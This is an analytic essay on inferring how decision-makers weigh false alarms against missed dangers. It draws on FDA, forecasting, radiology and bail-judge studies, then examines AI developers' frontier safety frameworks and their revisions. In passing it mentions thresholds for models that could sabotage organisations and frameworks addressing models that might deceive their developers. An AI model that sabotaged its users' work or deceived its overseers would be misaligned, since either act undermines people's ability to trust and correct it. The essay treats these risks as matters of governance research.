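With α at 2.5% and β at 15%, the right-hand side is about 4. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a new drug is equally likely to work or not, so the prior odds are 1 and R is also about 4. The FDA would be treating approving a useless drug as about four times as bad as rejecting an effective one. The table shows how R changes with the prior and with the trial's power (the chance that an effective drug passes). The values in the middle column are converted from their results, and those in the last column are calculated from their formula with a more pessimistic prior.

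| Power of the trial | R if half of drugs work | R if a quarter of drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that the usual standard suits only mild diseases. In their units, an R of 4 corresponds to a disease with a severity of about 0.02, far below that of pancreatic cancer. But the size of the gap depends on the prior chance that a drug works. If only a quarter of drugs work, a regulator that regards the two errors as almost equally bad would choose the usual standard. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that this prior strongly affects their recommendations. Raising it from 50% to 60% for a pancreatic cancer drug raises the best error rate from 27.9% to 51.2%.

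A more basic objection is that the 2.5% standard may not reflect any weighing of harms to patients. The paper itself notes that the usual error rates came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. One rate can't be optimal for every disease, so the regulator is presumably following a convention at least some of the time. It may also be considering harm to itself. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that approving a bad drug hurts the FDA more than rejecting a good one, because newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug but rarely find the people a rejected drug would have saved. A reader can't tell from an inferred ratio whether it reflects this motive or concern for patients.

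### Separating skill from the cutoff

A company running a drug trial can reduce both error rates by recruiting more patients. A weather forecaster has only the evidence available when a storm approaches, so the error rates depend on both the forecaster's skill and how readily they issue a warning. Anyone inferring a cost ratio has to separate these two influences.

Suppose that one severe storm in ten produces a tornado. A forecast office warns the public about 80% of the storms that do and 20% of those that don't. A few years later, it warns about only 70% of the tornadoes. The forecasters may have become more reluctant to risk false alarms, or worse at reading radar images. Reluctance is the more likely explanation if they also warn about fewer of the storms that don't produce tornadoes, and worse radar reading is more likely if that share has stayed at 20% or risen.

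The drug formula can be adapted to this case if the evidence about each kind of storm is normally distributed with the same spread. Here α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of tornadoes missed. The exponential on the formula's right-hand side is now the likelihood ratio at which the office warns. R is the prior odds against a tornado, 9 to 1, divided by this ratio. The sum z(α) + z(β) measures skill as the distance, in standard deviations, between the typical evidence for a tornado and that for a harmless storm.

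| Forecast office | Tornadoes warned about | False-alarm rate | Skill | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 9 |
| Later, if only the cutoff changed | 70% | 12% | 1.7 | about 5 |
| Later, if only skill changed | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 9 |

If the false-alarm rate fell to 12%, the forecasters are as good as before but now give less weight to a missed tornado. If it rose to 30%, the office's cost ratio is unchanged but its forecasts are worse. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many harmless storms the office considered, because the false-alarm rate can't be calculated from a record of warnings and tornadoes alone.

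Differences in skill can also mislead an analyst who looks only at how often someone acts. Suppose two radiologists read chest X-rays from similar groups of patients, a tenth of whom have pneumonia, and both consider a missed case 30 times as bad as a false diagnosis. If their skills are 1.7 and 1.0 on the scale above, the better reader flags about half the patients and the weaker one about three quarters, because the weaker reader can confidently clear fewer people. An analyst who assumed both had a skill of 1.7 would attribute the difference to their values and infer a cost ratio of more than 100 for the weaker reader.

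Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, examined this problem using radiologists' diagnoses of pneumonia. They allow doctors to differ in both preferences and skill, whereas standard methods assume that only preferences explain why doctors make different decisions about similar patients. They show that the data can narrow down both if patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random, so that each radiologist sees a similar mix of sick and healthy patients.

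Random assignment makes the radiologists' records comparable. If the radiologists differed only in their cutoffs, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases must be less accurate. Diagnosis rates varied widely in the study, and Chan and colleagues found evidence that differences in skill explained much of the variation. They describe skill and preferences as only "partially identified", meaning that the data limit each to a range. Getting a single cost ratio from these ranges requires further assumptions, such as the normal curves used in the forecasting example.

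*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* separates how readily doctors order a scan for a given patient from how much their patients benefit from one. Otherwise, a doctor who sees sicker patients could look unusually keen on testing. Currie and MacLeod distinguish skill at performing procedures from skill at diagnosis. They find that doctors whose decisions respond more to information about a patient's condition achieve better results, and that doctors use the same information in different ways. Likewise, two AI developers could reach different decisions from identical test results because one interprets them better. The developer that designates more models might also be the one with the poorer tests.

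### When no cost ratio fits

The methods so far assume that the decision-maker judges probabilities correctly. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tests this assumption on New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges base these decisions on predictions of whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, as *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains. A judge who detains someone may dislike missed court dates more than other judges do, may have noticed something in the courtroom that the researcher cannot see, or may have misjudged the risk.

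Researchers can also find out whether released defendants returned to court, but not what detained defendants would have done. Rambachan proved in a 2022 working paper that no pattern of decisions can show that a judge predicts badly if the missing outcomes could take any value, or if every characteristic of a defendant could affect how much the judge minds each error. In either case, some set of preferences would explain anything the judge did.

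To make a test possible, the researcher has to specify which characteristics can affect a judge's preferences directly. For example, a defendant's race might affect a judge's decision through prejudice, while a record of missed court dates might only help the judge predict whether the defendant will miss another. The researcher also needs limits on the missing outcomes, which the near-random assignment of judges to defendants provides.

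Suppose, for example, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released fail to appear. A strict judge with a similar mix of defendants releases 60 of every 100, and 9 fail to appear. The lenient judge's 10 detainees might all have appeared or all failed to appear, so between 18 and 28 of every 100 defendants would fail to appear if released. The strict judge released 9 of them, so the 40 defendants that judge detained must include between 9 and 19, which puts their average risk between 22.5% and 47.5%. Without the lenient judge's record, that risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

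Suppose the strict judge predicts risk accurately, detains everyone whose risk is above a single cutoff and releases everyone else. The cutoff must then lie between the average risk of those released, which is 15%, and the average risk of those detained, which is at most 47.5%. This implies that the judge treats releasing someone who fails to appear as between 1.1 and 5.7 times as bad as detaining someone who would have appeared. The range holds even if the judge saw useful information in court that the researcher did not.

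Sometimes the limits contradict each other. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records of missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some defendants with short records, of whom at most 25% would have failed to appear. The cutoff would have to be at least 40% and at most 25%. No cost ratio can explain these decisions, unless the judge had some other reason to treat the two groups differently.

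Using data from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges fail a test of this kind. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. The main weakness of the result is that it tests the judge's predictions and the researcher's assumption about the judge's preferences together. A judge who detains people with long records because they seem to deserve it may fail despite predicting perfectly well, because the assumption about preferences is wrong. Rambachan tries a range of such assumptions and still finds that these judges fail.

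Judges make many similar decisions and predict a defined outcome, yet at least a fifth of them made choices that no cost ratio could explain under the study's assumptions. AI developers are predicting something much less familiar, so a ratio calculated from a developer's decisions could partly reflect its prediction mistakes. An outsider with only a few decisions to study would have little chance of detecting those mistakes.

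### What a credible estimate requires

These studies worked as well as they did because of the data they had. The table lists the conditions that mattered most and shows how far AI developers' decisions meet them.

| Condition | Example from another field | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable decisions | 242 decisions about pesticide uses | Mostly unmet: each developer releases a few major models a year, and the tests keep changing |
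| Known outcomes | Court records for released defendants | Mostly unmet: a missed capability may never come to light |
| Different deciders facing similar cases | Near-random assignment of patients and defendants | Unmet: each developer judges its own models |
| The decider's evidence on record | The EPA's published risk estimates | Partly met: developers publish some test results but seldom a probability |
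| Losses measured in money | Growers' losses from a ban | Mostly unmet: outsiders have to estimate the cost of restrictions |
| A stable rule | The FDA's 2.5% standard | Partly met: frameworks are public, but developers revise them |

No study met every condition. The EPA study had no random assignment and the FDA calculation used no individual decisions, so each relied on an assumption that strongly affected its answer. The number of decisions is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a developer may assess each model for several kinds of risk. If 12 companies each assessed three models a year for three kinds of risk, they would make 108 decisions annually. But most would probably be clear-cut, and they would concern different harms, so an analyst could not treat them as 108 observations of one cutoff.

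Later testing could supply some of the missing outcomes. Outside researchers who find new ways to draw out an old model's abilities may discover that it already had a dangerous capability when its developer left it undesignated. The share of undesignated models found to have such a capability would play the same role as the share of released defendants who fail to appear, and would put a lower limit on the cutoff. It is harder to establish that a developer designated a model by mistake, because repeated failure to find a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

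The lack of comparable cases may be the easiest problem to fix. An independent body could compile test results from past models, remove the names, and ask safety teams at several companies to state a probability and a decision for each one. Because every team would judge the same cases, the body could separate differences in their probabilities from differences in their cutoffs. If it included models whose abilities later became clear, it could also check how accurate the teams' probabilities were. However, a team risks no revenue by recommending a delay in an exercise, so it might choose a lower cutoff than its company would use for a real launch.

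## What the published criteria say, and how revisions changed them

An outsider studying an AI developer's decisions needs to know which rule the developer was applying at the time, and the rules change often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, and by July 2026 the company had revised it eight times, including five times in 2026. Versions 3.0 to 3.3 each lasted about six weeks or less, so Anthropic can't have made many decisions about major models under any one of them.

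The revisions are also evidence. A developer may rewrite a threshold because it has changed its mind about how bad the harm would be, how likely its models are to have the capability, or which capability matters. It may also rewrite one because the required safeguards now cost more or less, which changes R even if its view of the harm stays the same.

### Anthropic's current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to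 develop a novel weapon. Another threshold covers models that could plausibly sabotage the work of organisations relying on them, in ways that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The last covers models that automate or dramatically accelerate research, though for now Anthropic tests only for the acceleration of AI research.

All the thresholds concern very severe harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Only the novel-weapons threshold has a benchmark that readers could quantify, because the weapon must be capable of causing an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

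The standard of evidence is a "strong argument". For the novel-weapons threshold, the developer should argue that using the model or stealing its weights will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. The developer bears this burden of proof only after the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic doesn't set a standard of proof for deciding whether a model has crossed it. The company concedes that it cannot yet specify which tests will determine this, and that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

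For each threshold, Anthropic has a plan that it intends to follow whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. When a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. These two responses would have very different costs, so they have different cutoffs.

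Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. A cost ratio would naturally belong in the report's explanation, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to quantify either the risks or the benefits.

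### How other developers' criteria compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's policy, because it also describes capabilities and attaches safeguards to them. It defines severe harm more concretely, in casualties and dollars. At the first of its two levels, High, a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. At the second, Critical, a model could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

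Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could, without precautions, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the first level for biological and other weapons of mass destruction if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company then reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

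Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the highest level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, and Meta would then stop development. Meta would not release a model that gives significant help without enabling the whole scenario. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 instead limits how often a model may answer dangerous questions.

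| Criterion | Severity named | What the developer has to establish | What follows | Implication for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The model can replace a world-leading specialist | Existing protections cover more uses | Probably low, since the added cost is modest |
| Anthropic 3.4, sabotage | Much higher odds of a global catastrophe | Sabotage is plausible | Anthropic reports on risks and monitoring | Low, but with no number |
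| Anthropic 3.4, automated research | Threats to international security | Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automation | Security research, monitoring and outside review | Above or below 50%, depending on the reading |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | The model has the described ability | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | Higher at the Critical level, unless the harm rises as much as the cost |
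| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe" | The model adds expected harm | Safety case before release | No probability |
| Meta, February 2025 | Catastrophic outcomes | The model uniquely enables a threat scenario | Development stops | Higher than for a cheaper response to the same harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | xAI can deploy the model | None, since the test measures safeguards |

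Developers may track different risks because they set different thresholds for severity. Suppose a cyberattack causes $300 billion of damage without killing anyone or destabilising the world. That is severe enough for OpenAI's framework but probably not for Anthropic's. OpenAI could therefore designate a model for its cyber capabilities while Anthropic's policy required no designation, even if the two companies had identical cost ratios.

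Meta's highest level requires a model to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so whether a model has the capability depends partly on what other models can do. However dangerous a model was, it would fall below that level if attackers could cause the same catastrophe with another company's model. A decision not to designate it would be evidence that such alternatives exist and would put no useful upper bound on Meta's R.

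### Why the wording fixes no probability

Words like "plausible" and "likely" indicate roughly where a cutoff might be, but small differences in interpretation produce large differences in R. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies when it is plausible that a model could do the damage. Taking "plausible" to mean a 5% chance implies an R of 19, while taking it to mean a 30% chance implies an R of about 2.3.

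The automated-research threshold contains several such words. Anthropic considers it met if the company determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. For the acceleration test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

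Suppose Anthropic thinks a doubling is 60% likely and that, if it happens, there is a 30% chance that automation is substantially responsible. Anthropic then expects the doubling and finds automation a plausible explanation, so it might consider the threshold met if it also expects further acceleration. But the probability of a doubling for which automation is substantially responsible is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. On this reading, the cutoff is at most 18% and R is at least about 4.6.

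Anthropic probably chose its wording to describe the capability, without intending to set a standard of proof. A stricter reader would take "determine" to mean that Anthropic must find an automation-driven doubling more likely than not. The cutoff would then be at least 50% and R at most 1, so Anthropic would consider a false alarm at least as bad as a missed danger. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic associates the capability with threats to international security.

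### What the numerical criteria measure

Several frameworks contain numbers, and the most detailed are in Anthropic's footnotes. For novel weapons, the "well-resourced" team might have millions of dollars and the help of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The specialists the model replaces must be rare, for example a few hundred in the world. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could have done with the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison were with today's models instead, each new model might add only a little help, and a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any one model crossing the threshold.

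For automated research, models count as competitive with human staff if they cost no more than five times as much. If Anthropic's researchers and engineers cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the criterion. OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses a comparable number for speed. To reach its Critical level for self-improvement, AI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months.

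Anthropic's doubling criterion requires two years of progress in one, which is stricter than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate of progress, the improvement in one year would be about 81-fold. Anthropic says this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

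A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how much judgement a numerical criterion can leave. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration indicated by its leading measures below a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, as in Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Measurements of research progress are probably nowhere near precise enough to distinguish the two.

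METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Those conclusions are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. A developer that misses an early warning loses time to prepare, which is a much smaller harm than a catastrophe. An outsider who inferred a cost ratio from this threshold using the harm of a catastrophe would therefore get the wrong ratio. In November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

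None of these numbers is a probability that a model has a dangerous capability. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks most like one, but it caps the rate at which the model answers restricted questions after xAI has added its safeguards. That rate doesn't measure capability, since a model that knows nothing about pathogens would fail if it answered every question, and a highly capable model would pass if it refused nearly all of them. The limit reflects how effective xAI wants its safeguards to be, not how sure xAI must be of a danger before adding them.

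### From fixed tests to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to specify tests in advance. Version 2.0 dropped this requirement in October 2024, well before the larger rewrite of 2026. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative about the capability it was worried about, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

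Fixed tests would have been useful for inferring a cost ratio. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability has an 80% chance of passing a published test and a model without it has a 10% chance. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and a fail has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. A developer that commits to designating every model that passes and none that fails must have an evidence cutoff between those two figures. With a prior of 5%, its R would be between about 2.4 and 86. This range is wide, but an outsider could calculate it before the developer made any decisions. If the developer can choose its tests and arguments for each model, an outsider can no longer do this calculation from the published text.

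The change also required Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so an uncertain result now counted in favour of designation. This suggests a lower cutoff, though the effect in practice depended largely on how strictly Anthropic judged its own case.

Anthropic removed other safety margins in the same revision. It replaced a required sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold with informal estimates of how fast capabilities would improve. Anthropic said that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It also lengthened the maximum time between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic could have made both changes without changing its view of the harm, since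 it had learned that its tests were less informative, or harder to do well, than it had assumed.

For one capability, Anthropic did change its view of the harm. The original policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Version 2.0 made this a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first described didn't justify the stronger safeguards. In the terms used here, its estimate of the harm term fell, and so did its R for requiring those safeguards. But further testing was a less burdensome response, so its cutoff could have been as low as the old one or lower.

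### When safeguards become cheaper

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the list of attackers that the company's security had to withstand. The only insiders the previous version had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that this hardly affected the risk, since few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For biological weapons, its main worry was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which they were more likely to do with a clever prompt than by theft.

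Suppose that the full safeguards cost $50 million and avert half of a $5 billion harm. Adopting them is worthwhile once the probability that a model has the capability exceeds 50 / (0.5 × 5,000), or 2%. If leaving out insiders reduces the cost to $40 million and the share of harm averted to 49%, the cutoff falls to about 1.6%. By this calculation, a company with cheaper and slightly weaker safeguards should designate models more readily. Anthropic first activated these safeguards in the same month. An outsider who compared that decision with earlier ones could mistake the effect of cheaper safeguards for greater concern about biological weapons.

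### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would presumably have to pause. Version 3.0 removed this commitment in February 2026 and moved the most demanding security standards into the recommendations for the whole industry.

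Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. Capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had shown little interest in regulating the risks, and a single company might be unable to meet the higher safety standards alone. Anthropic could have defined those standards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In version 3.0, it also argued that a careful company that paused while others continued could leave the world less safe.

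Biology was the developer's main example of ambiguity. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe. But passing those tests is weak evidence of danger, and laboratory studies take so long that newer models appear before the studies finish. The likelihood ratio of a pass is now close to 1, so the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said Anthropic "broke promises that many people relied upon" for important decisions. A personal account of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, anticipated this reaction but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them.

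In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have credibly signalled serious danger, whereas a report admitting to high risk is much easier to ignore. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would break.

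They also describe an incentive problem that the old pledge created. Designating a model could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave the company a reason not to designate one. The two-error rule predicts this, because a higher loss term raises the cutoff.

Removing the pledge should have the opposite effect, so R is a misleading measure of caution. Suppose a capability would cause $10 billion of expected harm if Anthropic did nothing. Under the old policy, designating a model costs $1 billion and averts 80% of the harm. Under the new policy, designation costs $10 million and averts 10%.

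| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguards | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Harm averted if the capability is present | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Cutoff | 12.5% | 1% |
| Implied R | 7 | 99 |

The company values the harm as before, but each designation now provides an eighth of the protection. An outsider who saw only the cutoffs would wrongly conclude that the company had become about 14 times as worried about missing a danger. Comparing ratios across the two policies would be meaningless without an estimate of how much protection a designation provides under each.

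The size of this effect depends on whether Anthropic would really have paused. If Williams and Freund were right that a pause was always unlikely, the old loss term never included the full cost of one, and the true cutoff was lower than the text implied. Anthropic also kept its existing protections, so the change mainly affected how it would respond to more capable future models.

### Categories that disappeared

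Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment but set no formal threshold for them. Version 3.0 removed cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain the removals in the new policy, and suggest that it may consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

If they are right, Anthropic lowered the harm term so far that a threshold was no longer worth having. But the policy's focus on the most extreme harms could also explain the decision, with Anthropic handling cyberattacks under its other policies. A reader can't infer a cutoff of 100% from a missing category, because the company may still restrict a model for reasons given in those policies.

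Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Previously, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It adopted version 3.0 two weeks later. The only remaining threshold for automated research was much higher, roughly the level previously used for the next tier.

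The timing invites suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was approaching it. A company that wanted to avoid a false negative could have designated the model. But Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement. Such a report was a large part of what a designation would have required, so the refusal to designate the model puts only a weak upper bound on Anthropic's R.

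### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that many existing models already met the literal wording of the novel-weapons threshold. It then revised the wording in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its changelog.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
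| What the model must do | Significantly help attackers | Replace scarce expertise from design to use of the weapon |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert support | Well-resourced teams |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | None stated | Help from the best AI models of 2023 |

The revision made one part of the threshold broader and another narrower. A weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, so more weapons count. But the old wording, "significantly help", could cover a model that saves an expert a few weeks of reading, while the new wording requires the model to do work that would otherwise need one of the world's few leading specialists. For a model that is useful but can't replace an expert, the second change matters more.

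Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that a model significantly helps a team with a very dangerous weapon, but sees only a 5% chance that it can replace a specialist. With a cutoff of 10%, Anthropic would designate the model under the old wording but not under the new one, even though its beliefs and costs are the same in both cases. An outsider who overlooked the revision and used 90% for both decisions would conclude from the second that the cutoff was at least 90% and R at most 0.11. Anthropic would then look at least nine times as worried about restricting a safe model as about missing a dangerous one.

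There is a reasonable case for the revision, because a threshold that nearly every model meets can't distinguish the dangerous ones. And if Anthropic wasn't acting on the literal wording, the text misled anyone who tried to infer its values. The case against the revision is that Anthropic resolved the conflict by changing the text instead of designating the models. Its published reason is consistent with both accounts. If Anthropic had published the probability it assigned to the same model under each wording, readers could have seen how much the definition changed.

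### Redefining accelerated research

The surviving threshold for automated research changed twice more. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much productivity from researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall.

Version 3.4 made the test harder to meet. Anthropic had previously compared the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress now also has to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The continuing trend has to seem "likely" to produce even greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

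Suppose that progress without AI has slowed to 40% of its earlier peak, perhaps because easy improvements have run out, and that AI tools bring it back up to 90%. Progress is then 2.25 times as fast as without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4, because progress is still slower than at its peak. Anthropic's changelog discusses a case like this and says the company would not consider the threshold crossed, since other factors might continue to cancel out the acceleration from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it says has been difficult to define.

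This explanation makes sense if the threshold is about runaway progress. It makes less sense if the worry is how much Anthropic's research depends on AI systems that people don't fully understand, because that dependence could be just as great if progress were slow. The revision took effect a week before 15 July, and METR thought the models of that date might plausibly have crossed the threshold, so the case was close even under the stricter wording. The revision is best treated as a change of definition, with no clear implication for R.

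### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first framework, published in beta in December 2023, OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, once before safeguards and once after. It could release only models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and could further develop only those rated high or lower. A decision to release a model therefore combined judgements about what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked. An outsider couldn't have told whether a medium rating meant that OpenAI doubted the model's capability or trusted its safeguards.

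Since the April 2025 version, OpenAI has decided whether a model has reached the High or Critical capability level separately from whether its safeguards are sufficient. This makes its designations much easier to interpret. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the main categories it tracks, and said it would deal with that risk through other policies. As with Anthropic and cyberattacks, the omission could reflect a lower estimate of the harm or a decision about where to manage it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again, though its designation of Astra in September still relied on the Critical level.

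Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February revision added recommended security levels for each capability and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. The September revision added a capability level for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. These additional reviews produce more decisions, which could eventually show whether Google DeepMind uses a different cutoff for its own staff than for the public.

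It also reworded its threshold for biological weapons. In earlier versions, the test was whether a model would substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. In the September version, it is whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on how likely people are to misuse the model, so a model could greatly help an attacker and still add little expected harm if hardly anyone wanted to use it that way. An outsider inferring R from a decision under the new wording would have to avoid discounting the harm twice for the likelihood of misuse.

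### Precautions outside the thresholds

Developers can also take precautions that don't depend on a capability threshold. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research intended to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's new measures first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic is also considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

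The wait applies to every frontier model, so Anthropic doesn't need test results to trigger it. Waiting is worthwhile if the prior probability of danger, multiplied by the harm the wait would avert, is greater than the cost of waiting. If Anthropic's prior is 20%, the harm averted must be more than five times the cost. If its prior is 1%, the harm must be more than 100 times the cost. A fixed rule avoids disputes about how Anthropic interpreted a test, but its prior remains unknown.

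## What the record of designations implies

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have designated models for biological, cyber and research abilities, often without claiming to have found those abilities. Turning these decisions into bounds on R requires knowing the probability the developer had in mind, but developers explain their decisions mainly in words, in the system cards they publish with each model. The probabilities below are therefore illustrative.

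### Biology: the precautionary designations of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a package of stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but "could not rule out the need". The threshold for requiring them covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests of related skills, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists the tests, including trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring a biological weapon, probing by experts, and virology tasks.

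If Anthropic put the probability at 10%, its R was at least 9. If it put the probability at 30%, R was at least 2.3.

A second decision from the same launch sets a maximum for R. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards after finding that the model's improvements were more modest and did not approach the threshold. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the record, because the company, the threshold and the safeguards were the same in both cases. If Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 a 2% chance of having the capability, R was at most 49. But Anthropic may have thought the chance was 0.1%, which would raise the maximum to 999.

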